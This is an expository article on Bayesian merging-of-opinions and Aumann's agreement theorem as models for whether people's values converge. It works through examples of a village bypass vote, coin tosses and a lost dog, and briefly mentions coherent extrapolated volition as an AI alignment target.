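# Bayesian merging-of-opinions and agreement theorems as models for the convergence of values

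## Beliefs, values and the kinds of convergence

Merging-of-opinions and agreement theorems are results in probability theory about when rational people must come to hold the same beliefs. The two best known are David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem of 1962 and Robert Aumann's of 1976. Blackwell and Dubins proved that people who start from different but compatible opinions and keep observing the same evidence indefinitely will eventually make nearly the same forecasts. Aumann proved that people who start from the same opinions and then learn different things cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, part of an online lecture series in economics, contrasts the two theorems by what people share, which is the evidence in Blackwell and Dubins and the starting opinions in Aumann.

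Both theorems concern beliefs about how things are. People also differ in what they want, and even complete agreement about the facts might not remove those differences. The question is whether values also converge, so that people who want different things would come to want the same things if they were rational and had learned enough.

Whether people's values would converge on reflection matters both for plans meant to serve everybody and for moral philosophy. Some theories of welfare judge how well a person's life goes by what she would want on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which is what a person would prefer after thorough, calm deliberation with full information and no errors in reasoning. Such a theory can serve one person even if her neighbour's reflection would lead elsewhere, but a plan for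 everybody depends on people wanting the same things on reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wish they were, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the condition: the AI acts only to the extent that most people, so improved, would want the same things. If they agreed on little beyond not wanting to be destroyed, as they might, the AI would have little to do. In moral philosophy, Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports that many philosophers take lasting disagreement among rational, fully informed people as a refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral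 facts.

### Credences and how evidence moves them

Ann and Bob live in a village on a busy road. The council proposes a bypass across a meadow, and nobody is sure that it would reduce accidents. Ann's credence that it would is 0.5. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. A prior is a credence before some piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the credence afterwards.

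The council now sends lorries round another way for a month and counts the accidents. Ann thinks that a good result has probability 0.8 if the bypass would work and 0.2 if it would not. Her prior therefore covers four possibilities:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass would work | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bypass would fail | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose that the result is good. Bayesians hold that Ann should conditionalize, which means that her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given the evidence E:

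new P(A) = P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. First, Ann sets her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, here the right-hand column. Then she multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The surviving 0.4 and 0.1 double, and her credence that the bypass would work becomes 0.8. She uses a common factor because both surviving possibilities fit the evidence, so the evidence alone gives her no reason to change the ratio between them. After a bad result, the same steps would have made her credence 0.2.

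Bob reads the trial exactly as Ann does but starts out sceptical, with a prior of 0.2. One good month takes him to 0.5. If two more good months follow, and the monthly results are independent given whether the bypass would work, Bob goes to 0.8 and then 0.94, while Ann goes from 0.8 to 0.94 and then 0.98. The gap between them, 0.3 at the start and still 0.3 after the first month, falls to 0.14 and then to about 0.04. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem generalises this pattern. It does not imply that Bob was wrong to begin at 0.2, and Bayesians disagree about whether he was. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the probability rules, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, usually by spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise.

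Before the first month begins, Ann gives a good result probability 0.5, so her next credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The average of those is 0.5, her current credence. A quantity whose present value always equals its expected later value is called a martingale. The two possible moves need not be equal in size. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, describe an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and whose credence that the underlying chance is not one half has risen to 0.84. The analyst thinks a sixth success is 80% likely. A success would raise that credence to about 0.90, and a failure would cut it to about 0.60. The likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel, since 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84.

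So a person who conditionalizes can expect her opinion to change, but not in a particular direction. If she expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her credence on balance, she should have raised it already. She also tends to become more certain as her opinion changes. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin 2019) shows that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty, if movement is measured as the squared change in credence and the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p). In Ann's case, either result of the trial moves her credence by 0.3, so the movement is 0.09. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

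### Utility and expected utility

Ann cannot decide how to vote on the bypass from her beliefs alone. She also needs to consider how much she wants each outcome, which decision theorists represent with a utility function that assigns a number to each one. We can set the present state of the village, road and meadow at 0 for both Ann and Bob. Ann gives 10 to a bypass that works and −5 to one that fails, which would waste the money and the meadow. Bob, who cares much more about the meadow, gives 4 to a bypass that works and −8 to one that fails.

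The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares utility to temperature. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so "twice as hot" means nothing. Similarly, Ann's 10 and Bob's 4 do not show that Ann cares more about the road than Bob does. But the ratios of differences within one person's function are meaningful. Ann's gain from success would be twice her loss from failure, while Bob's loss would be twice his gain.

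The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by the person's credence that the act would lead to it:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

According to orthodox decision theory, each person should choose an act with the highest expected utility. To isolate the effect of values, suppose Bob had started from Ann's credence of 0.5. Building then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 for Ann and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2 for Bob. Not building is worth 0 to each, so Ann votes to build and Bob votes against, although they agree about every fact. Ann favours building when her credence is above one third, and Bob only when his is above two thirds.

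| Shared credence that the bypass would work | EU of building, Ann | EU of building, Bob | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | −5.6 | both against |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 | Ann for, Bob against |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1.6 | both for |

A month's trial would end this quarrel whatever the result, because it would leave them both at 0.8 or both at 0.2. The trial would not change any number in either function.

### Basic and instrumental values

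In the example, the wish for a bypass changed, but neither Ann nor Bob wants a bypass for its own sake. Ann wants fewer people hurt. Bob wants that too, and he also wants the meadow to survive, whether or not anyone walks in it. A person's basic values are the things she wants for their own sake, and her instrumental values are the things she wants as a means to something else. Philosophers also use other names for the pair, such as intrinsic and extrinsic, or fundamental and derived. A person can want the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

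Instrumental values closely follow beliefs. How strongly a rational person wants a means depends on how much she wants the end and how useful she believes the means to be, so any new belief about its usefulness changes how much she wants it. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. She then strongly prefers that ticket, though she wanted a winning ticket all along. Yudkowsky opens with a similar case, in which Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Yudkowsky counts Fred as wanting box B in the sense that matters. Corrections like these are the easy part of working out what people would want if they knew more. Theorems about belief apply to them directly, because when two people share their basic values, bringing their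 credences together also brings their instrumental values together.

The hard part is the values that are not instrumental. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest finding them by asking a person to justify a preference, then to justify the preference she cites in support, and so on until she can say only that she likes one thing more than the other. People seldom get that far, so agreement on means can be mistaken for agreement on ends. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies humanity's long-term prospects, gives health as an example. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only the satisfaction of preferences matters will both fund hospitals, but if they had the power to reshape lives entirely, they might create very different lives.

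Whether basic values change is disputed. Strohmaier and Messerli think they do, but take seriously the older view that only information changes and the deepest preferences stay fixed. If that view is right, two people with different basic values would never come closer in them, however long they reflected, and the search for a theorem about converging values could end. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on preferences supports the view that basic values change, citing many successful explanations of behaviour that appeal to preferences altered by imitation, parental influence or habit. Some of those alterations could be changes of belief, so the evidence isn't proof, but it would be odd if none were changes in basic values.

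If basic values do change, they need not change as credences do. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between police training and a job in conservation. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work, so she can predict that police training would make her value conformity more. Her valuation of conformity is therefore not a martingale, because its expected later level, on the supposition that she joins the police, is higher than its present level. Such a foreseeable drift would be a mistake in a credence, but it is much less clear that it is a mistake in Aneri's values.

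### Five senses of convergence

People who say that values converge may have any of five things in mind, and each can hold where another fails.

- Settling: one person's values stop changing. Ann may settle for good on putting safety first and Bob on putting the meadow first, and they will be as far apart as ever.
- Mutual approach: two people's values come closer together. Two friends may grow more alike every year while both go on changing, so that neither settles.
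- Approach to a correct answer, supposing that there is one. Two members of a cult may draw closer to each other while both move away from it.
- Momentary agreement: people want the same things at one time. Two students may leave a seminar of one mind and spend the next forty years drifting apart.
- Agreement in action: people do the same thing while wanting different things. With a shared credence of 0.8, Ann and Bob both vote for the bypass.

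Some of these senses of convergence imply others. If there is a single correct answer and two people's values both approach it arbitrarily closely, then their values also approach each other, and each person's values settle. The converse does not hold, because two people may settle on the same view when that view is wrong or when the question has no correct answer.

Mutual approach also needs a measure of distance, which is harder to find for utilities than for credences because utilities don't share a fixed scale from 0 to 1. One convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. On that scale, leaving the village as it is scores one third for Ann and two thirds for Bob, a gap of one third. A different convention would give a different gap, so any claim that two people's values have moved closer depends partly on the choice of scale.

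Forethought's essay asks for a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power come to hold an accurate view of what is good and are moved by it to act. The second requirement matters because people might all come to believe the same things about the good and still want what they wanted before. One of the essay's reasons for doubting that present agreement will grow into such convergence is a comparison with walkers. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in heading will have put them far apart. Human moral reflection has so far covered something closer to the ten metres. The comparison assumes that reflection has no destination that draws people in, which is the point in dispute between those who expect reflection to unite people and those who do not.

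Agreement in action is the easiest of the five to bring about, because people can trade for it. Forethought imagines one person who cares a great deal about recycling and another who cares about litter. The first stops dropping litter in return for the second starting to recycle, and they then behave alike for as long as both keep to the bargain. Ann and Bob's agreement is just as easy to disturb. One bad month after the good one would return both their credences to 0.5, and they would vote against each other again.

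## How shared evidence brings opinions together: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Ann and Bob's credences about the bypass grew closer as the monthly results came in. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers almost any kind of shared evidence, including observations that are not independent. The agreement extends to forecasts of the whole future.

### The theorem

Two people watch the same endless series of observations, such as coin tosses. Before it begins, one has a prior P and the other a prior Q over all the infinite sequences that could occur. After n observations, both conditionalize on what they have seen. Each then has a probability for every event in the rest of the series, for instance that the next toss lands heads, or that heads make up more than 60% of tosses in the long run.

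The total variation distance between their forecasts is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

dₙ = largest value, over all events A, of |P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations)|

The distance is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one is certain that something will happen and the other is certain it won't. If the distance is 0.05, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.05, even if the event depends on the infinite future.

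The priors are compatible in the theorem's sense if one is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Compatible priors can still differ greatly, since one person may give an event probability 0.99 and the other 0.01.

The theorem is then:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to 0 as n grows, with Q-probability 1.

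The last phrase means that the person with prior Q gives probability 1, in advance, to their opinions merging. The other person does too if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Apart from compatible priors, the theorem requires that both people see the same observations and update by conditionalization. It doesn't involve either person's utility function.

Some larger groups also merge. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen describe a result that Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1990. It covers a group made up of finitely many people, whose priors are all absolutely continuous with respect to one another, and everyone whose prior is a weighted average of theirs. With probability 1 the whole group merges uniformly, which means that for any margin, there is a time after which all members'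 opinions stay within that margin of one another. Other infinite groups may lack this guarantee, even if every two members would merge.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose Ann and Bob watch repeated tosses of a coin without knowing its bias, which is its probability of landing heads. Both treat the tosses as independent given the bias. Each has a Beta prior, a standard way of spreading credence over the biases from 0 to 1. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Ann starts with Beta(1, 1), which spreads her credence evenly and gives heads a probability of 0.5. Bob starts with Beta(8, 2), which gives heads a probability of 0.8.

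After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Ann's posterior is Beta(61, 41) and Bob's is Beta(68, 42), so the probabilities they give to heads on the next toss are 61/102 and 68/110. The table continues the series, assuming that the share of heads remains 60%.

| Tosses | Ann's forecast for the next toss | Bob's forecast for the next toss | Total variation distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.54 |
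| 100 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.02 |

After 100 tosses, Ann and Bob would make nearly the same bet on the next one, but they still disagree about the long run. They differ most on whether heads will make up more than about 60.5% of all tosses. Ann gives this a probability of 0.45 and Bob gives it 0.62, a gap of 0.17.

In this model, as QuantEcon shows, the distance between two people's forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between their posteriors over the bias, because an infinite run of tosses would reveal the bias exactly. This also explains why the last column falls so slowly. The gap between the centres of the two posteriors shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the posteriors also narrow in proportion to 1/√n, so a given gap produces a larger distance between them. The distance therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n,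 and Ann and Bob need a hundred times as many tosses to cut it to a tenth.

### Why opinions merge

The proof tracks the likelihood ratio between the two priors. Let P be Ann's prior and Q Bob's, and let Zₙ be the probability that Q gave to the first n tosses divided by the probability that P gave to them. Before any toss the ratio is 1. If the first toss lands heads, it becomes 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and if tails, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ann thinks these equally likely, so her expectation of the next ratio is 1, the same as the present one. Her expectation also equals the present ratio at every later step, so the ratio is a martingale under her prior. To calculate the expectation, she multiplies each possible new ratio by her probability for the toss that would produce it, then adds the results. Her probabilities cancel with the denominators, leaving the present ratio multiplied by Bob's probabilities for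 the next toss, which sum to 1.

By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, a martingale that never falls below zero must converge to a limit. It behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If it swung between 1 and 2 forever, someone could make a sure profit by repeatedly joining at 1 and leaving at 2, which is impossible in a fair game. Zₙ therefore converges to a limit Z. Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, Zₙ is always Ann's expectation of Z given the tosses so far, and Z is greater than zero with Q-probability 1.

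The limit need not be 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses the ratio is about 0.84, and if the share of heads stays at 60% it will settle at about 0.81. Ann's prior gave the early tosses a somewhat higher probability than Bob's did, and it keeps that advantage for ever. What matters for merging is that the ratio stops moving. A formula connects this to the distance between the forecasts:

dₙ = (Ann's expectation, after n observations, of |Z − Zₙ|) / (2Zₙ)

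The rest of the series will change the ratio by a factor of Z/Zₙ. If Ann expects this factor to be very close to 1, almost any continuation is about as probable for Bob as for her, so their forecasts nearly coincide. The distance she expects between the factor and 1 is her expected value of |Z − Zₙ|, divided by Zₙ. As n grows, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number. Proving that the numerator goes to zero takes some care, because even when the ratio has almost settled, a tiny chance of an enormous rise could keep Ann's expected change large. QuantEcon's proof handles this by capping Z at a high value, proving the result for the capped part, and then raising the cap without limit.

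### When priors are incompatible

Now suppose that Ann is certain that the bias is 0.5 and Bob is certain that it is 0.6. Both regard every finite record of tosses as possible. But Ann gives probability 1 to heads making up exactly half of the tosses in the long run, and Bob gives this probability 0. No number of tosses will change either one's mind, so their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.1 apart and the total variation distance stays at 1.

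Some pairs of priors are partly compatible. In an exercise from QuantEcon, Cleo spreads her credence evenly over biases from 0 to 0.5, ruling out any bias towards heads, while Ann again spreads hers evenly from 0 to 1. The distance between their opinions always equals Ann's current credence that the bias is above 0.5. That credence goes to 0 if the coin favours tails, so their opinions merge, but it goes to 1 if the coin favours heads, so the distance approaches its maximum. Cleo, whose prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's, is sure that they will merge, but Ann gives this a probability of one half.

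Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, proved that every case of incomplete compatibility follows this pattern. A person's prior always splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's prior and a part that puts all its weight on events to which the other prior gives probability zero. Let δ be the weight of the first part. If the other person regards as possible any finite evidence that she does, she must give probability δ to their merging and 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1. She therefore gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. For Ann facing Cleo, δ is one half. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case in which δ is 1, and the law also yields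 its converse, that a person can be sure of merging only if her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's.

Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the classical theorem is largely a product of its strong assumption, but their own law supports a milder conclusion when the assumption is only slightly violated. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, objects that the classical theorem does not apply to two forecasters who agree about everything except two events, where each forecaster gives a different one of the events a probability of one in a million and the other forecaster gives it zero. Nielsen and Stewart's law does apply to these forecasters if they conditionalize on shared evidence, and each should then give probability 0.999999 to merging.

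It is harder to say why rational people should have compatible priors. Nielsen and Stewart argue that reason does not require it, and they ask whose prior everyone else's should be absolutely continuous with respect to. No single prior can play this role for all others when there are uncountably many possibilities, as there are with infinite sequences of tosses, because it cannot give each possibility a positive probability. The philosopher John Earman suggested that shared judgements about what has probability zero help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make scientists compatible by definition and leave open whether actual researchers are. Their argument seems right about rationality in general, although people who study the same coin with the same statistical model will often be compatible in practice. Players in a game who try to predict one another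 are less likely to be compatible.

Vovk proved a version of the theorem that does not require compatible priors. It replaces the probability-one guarantee with a sceptic who bets against both forecasters at the odds they announce. The sceptic can bet so that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's winnings from at least one forecaster grow without limit. If Ann insists on 0.5, Bob insists on 0.6 and the coin's bias is 0.6, the sceptic will bankrupt Ann. This result has no obvious counterpart for two people who disagree only about how much a meadow is worth, since no toss or accident count would settle a bet between them.

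### How long merging takes, and what can happen first

The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes, which Vovk calls a big disadvantage of his own version too. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially gave heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gave it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, the distance between their opinions had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In 80 further series, with biases drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, the distance still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. The slowest series to converge had biases below 0.004, values the optimist had initially considered very unlikely.

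The distance can also grow before it shrinks. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes, in which two people start 0.20 apart. One expects the first observation to leave them 0.23 apart on average and the other expects 0.30, although both know that the second will bring them into complete agreement.

People only ever have finite evidence, so these early movements matter. In a well-known experiment of 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues showed the same conflicting studies of whether the death penalty deters crime to people who disagreed about it, and the two sides moved further apart. Some psychologists thought that no rational way of handling evidence could have this effect. Nielsen and Stewart answer with the example of two polling experts. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party and candidates 3 and 4 to another, and each party will choose one of its two to stand in the general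 election. The experts give the candidates these chances of winning that election:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

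Both experts then learn that the parties have chosen candidates 1 and 3. The first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it picked its stronger one. Both conditionalize correctly, and the gap between their credences in a win for the first party doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence drives two people apart over a hypothesis in this way exactly when it counts against the hypothesis for the person who already doubted it more and in favour of it for the other. Ann and Bob could not have polarized over the bypass, because both thought a good month was four times as probable if the bypass would work as if it would fail. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem allows people to interpret a piece of evidence differently. It implies only that their forecasts will eventually converge if their priors are compatible.

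### Agreement without truth, and questions that evidence leaves open

People's opinions can merge without approaching the truth. Suppose that a machine makes the coin alternate between heads and tails forever, starting with heads. Ann and Bob will come to agree that each toss has an even chance of heads, and neither will ever notice the pattern, because both assume that the tosses are independent given the coin's bias.

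Even when Ann and Bob's assumptions are correct, their opinions do not fully merge with the truth. If the bias is exactly 0.6, someone who knows this is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.6. Ann and Bob always give that event probability zero because they spread their credence continuously over the possible biases. Their forecasts for the next toss approach 0.6, but QuantEcon points out that each of them stays at a total variation distance of 1 from the person who knows the bias. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not guarantee that Ann and Bob merge with each other on this coin either, because it allows exceptions among events to which they give probability zero. They do merge, but the proof requires the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

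Exceptions of probability zero also limit the theorems about learning the truth. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes a person who is certain that an unknown quantity is 0. She will never learn that it has any other value, yet Doob's theorem that people eventually learn the truth still holds for her, because she gives all other values probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart cite the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that such theorems show only that Bayesians are certain of reaching the truth, not that they will reach it. The same caution applies to merging, because the probability 1 in that theorem is assigned by one of the two people.

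To learn the truth, people also need different hypotheses to predict different observations, a condition Liang calls identifiability. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, either because it is lopsided or because it is fair and the tossing machine favours heads. If both explanations give every sequence of tosses the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. If Ann favours the coin explanation by three to one and Bob favours the machine explanation by three to one, they will make identical forecasts from the first toss but always disagree about the cause. Similarly, observations could not settle a disagreement between moral theories that predict the same observations.

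Disagreement can also persist when people are unsure how to interpret the signals they share, a result QuantEcon credits to Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz in 2016. In the village, suppose that the trial goes on indefinitely and that 60% of months are good. Ann and Bob both begin with a credence of 0.5 that the bypass would work, but they no longer know how closely the accident counts reflect its merits. Ann thinks a rate of 60% is three times as likely if the bypass would work as if it would fail. Bob thinks the reverse, because he expects a useful bypass to do much better than 60% and attributes a middling result to drivers taking care during the trial. Once both know the rate, they agree on how many good months to expect from then on. But Ann's credence that the bypass would work is now 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25, and more months like these will not change either.

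The two people began in agreement about the question they wanted answered, and after unlimited shared evidence they disagree about it. This does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers only events that the observations would eventually settle. The trial cannot settle their question, though building the bypass might.

### Uncertain evidence and weaker rules of probability

Conditionalization treats evidence as certain, but people often see things in poor light. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, which Stewart and Nielsen set out. An experience changes a person's credences in the possible observations E without making her certain of any one of them, and her other credences follow:

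new P(A) = sum over observations E of old P(A given E) × new P(E)

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that merging under this rule extends to shared uncertain evidence he calls solid but generally fails for evidence he calls fluid. Solid evidence fixes everyone's new credences in the observations, whatever they thought before, while the effect of fluid evidence depends partly on those earlier credences. Suppose Ann's credence that a coin landed heads is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8, and both catch a dim glimpse of the coin that seems to show heads. If the glimpse is solid, it might bring both to 0.75. If it is fluid, it might multiply each person's odds by three, taking Ann to 0.75 and Bob to 0.92.

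Huttegger's theorem needs extra conditions even for solid evidence. As Stewart and Nielsen state them, each person's credences in the observations must form a martingale, and events that a prior makes extremely improbable must stay improbable however much evidence accumulates. Perception and testimony probably resemble the fluid case at least sometimes, so rational people who share a great deal of experience may still have lasting disagreements.

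The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that if no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation for subjective probability, require this only for finite lists of events. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that without countable additivity, the opinions of people with compatible priors may fail to merge.

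In a version of their example, Bob is certain that a coin is fair and will remain so. Ann gives this probability one half, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that the coin is fair until some date and always lands tails after that. Under that hypothesis, she is certain the date exists but gives each particular date probability zero, which countable additivity would forbid. So after any number of tosses, she gives probability zero to the date having passed. Both hypotheses therefore make the record equally probable, and she stays at one half. Bob is certain that heads will come up infinitely often, while Ann always gives this probability one half. Yet Bob's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers, since half of her credence is in exactly what he believes.

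Pomatto and colleagues also identify which priors avoid this problem when each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes. A prior merges with every prior that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when it is not a mixture of two different priors that assign the same probability to every finite record. Every countably additive prior meets this condition, as do some priors that are not countably additive. Ann's prior does not, because its two halves assign the same probability to every finite run of tosses.

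## Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree: Aumann's theorem

Unlike the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, Aumann's theorem assumes a shared prior and private evidence, and it does not require a long series of observations. If two people's credences in an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then those credences must be equal, even if neither person knows what the other has seen.

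### Private information and common knowledge

Suppose a lost dog is in one of nine gardens, numbered 1 to 9. Ann and Bob both start by considering every garden equally likely, so they have a common prior. They want to know the probability that the dog is in garden 3 or 4, the two with ponds. One neighbour tells Ann whether the dog is in gardens 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Another tells Bob whether it is in gardens 1–4, gardens 5–8 or garden 9. Ann and Bob each know which answers the other could have heard, but not which one the other heard.

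The possible answers divide the gardens into groups called cells. Ann's information partition consists of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's consists of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Each person learns which of their cells contains the dog, but cannot tell apart the gardens inside it. The dog is in garden 1, so Ann's cell is {1, 2, 3} and her credence that the dog is by a pond is 1/3. Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4} and his credence is 1/2.

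In this model, a person knows whatever is true throughout her cell. Ann knows that Bob's credence is 1/2, because he would have heard the same answer whether the dog was in garden 1, 2 or 3. Bob knows that Ann's credence is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 whether she had heard 1–3 or 4–6. So they know each other's credences and still disagree. But Bob does not know that Ann knows his credence. As far as he can tell, the dog might be in garden 4, in which case Ann would have heard 4–6 and would not know whether Bob's credence was 1/2 or 0.

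An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains the idea with children who have mud on their foreheads. If there are two children, each sees the other's mud, so both know that at least one forehead is muddy. Neither knows that the other knows this, because her own forehead might be clean, and then the other child would see no mud. If a teacher announces in front of both that at least one forehead is muddy, this becomes common knowledge, even though both children already knew it.

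We can find what is common knowledge in the dog example by starting with Ann's cell that contains the true garden. We add all of Bob's cells that overlap with it, then all of Ann's cells that overlap with the result, and keep alternating until the set stops growing. If the dog is in garden 1, the set grows from gardens 1–3 to 1–4, 1–6, 1–8 and finally all nine. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout the final set. Ann's credence of 1/3 is not common knowledge, because it would have been 0 if the dog had been in garden 7, 8 or 9.

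### The theorem and its proof

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the following:

If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Call the event A, the common prior P, and the final set from the procedure above M. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, which we can call C₁, C₂ and so on. Since Ann's credence in A is common knowledge, it must have the same value q in every one of these cells. By the definition of conditional probability, for each cell:

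P(A and Cⱼ) = q × P(Cⱼ)

Adding these equations over all of Ann's cells in M gives P(A and M) = q × P(M), so q = P(A given M). M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition. If his credence in A is r in each of those cells, the same addition gives r = P(A given M), so q = r.

The proof resembles an argument about averages. If every class in a school has an average mark of 60, then so does the whole school. If the pupils are also sorted into houses, and all the houses have the same average as each other, that average must be 60 too. The common prior matters because it ensures that Ann and Bob are averaging over the same school. If Bob had a different prior, Q, his credence would be Q(A given M), which could be any number from 0 to 1.

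### Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Ann and Bob's credences about the dog aren't yet common knowledge, so they can still differ. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior and finite partitions will reach agreement if they take turns announcing their credences and update after each announcement, even if they give no reasons.

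| Announcement | What it reveals | Gardens still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | She did not hear 7–9, or she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | He heard 1–4, or he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | The dog is not in garden 4, or she would have worked that out from Bob's answer and said 1 | 1–3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing new | 1–3 |

Ann announces the same number twice, but Bob learns something new from her second announcement because she makes it after hearing his. He rules out garden 4 and changes his credence to 1/3. Their credences are now equal and common knowledge.

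Aaronson explains why such a conversation must end. As long as two people with a common prior disagree, an announcement by one of them must split a cell in the other's partition. Cells never rejoin, and there are finitely many possibilities, so only finitely many splits can happen. Ann's first announcement splits Bob's cell {5, 6, 7, 8}, even though the dog is not in any of those gardens. Bob's reply separates garden 4 from the others in Ann's cell {4, 5, 6}, and her second announcement separates it from the others in Bob's cell {1, 2, 3, 4}.

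Two people can move toward agreement for a long time without changing their stated credences. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number n, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree at the next one. Different evidence can also produce the same credence. In an example from Aumann, two people start with their credence spread evenly over the possible biases of a coin, and each tosses it in private. One then gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and the other gives it 1/3. If both know that each of them tossed once, they can infer one head and one tail and settle on 1/2. But three heads and a tail would also have produced 2/3, so if they do not know how often the other tossed, they may need several rounds of exchanging credences to agree.

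The process is inference rather than compromise. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. The coin is tossed twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen at random, without knowing whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When one announces this, the other infers that the first person also saw heads, perhaps on a different toss, and becomes about 94% confident, whereas a compromise between their credences would have stayed at 90%.

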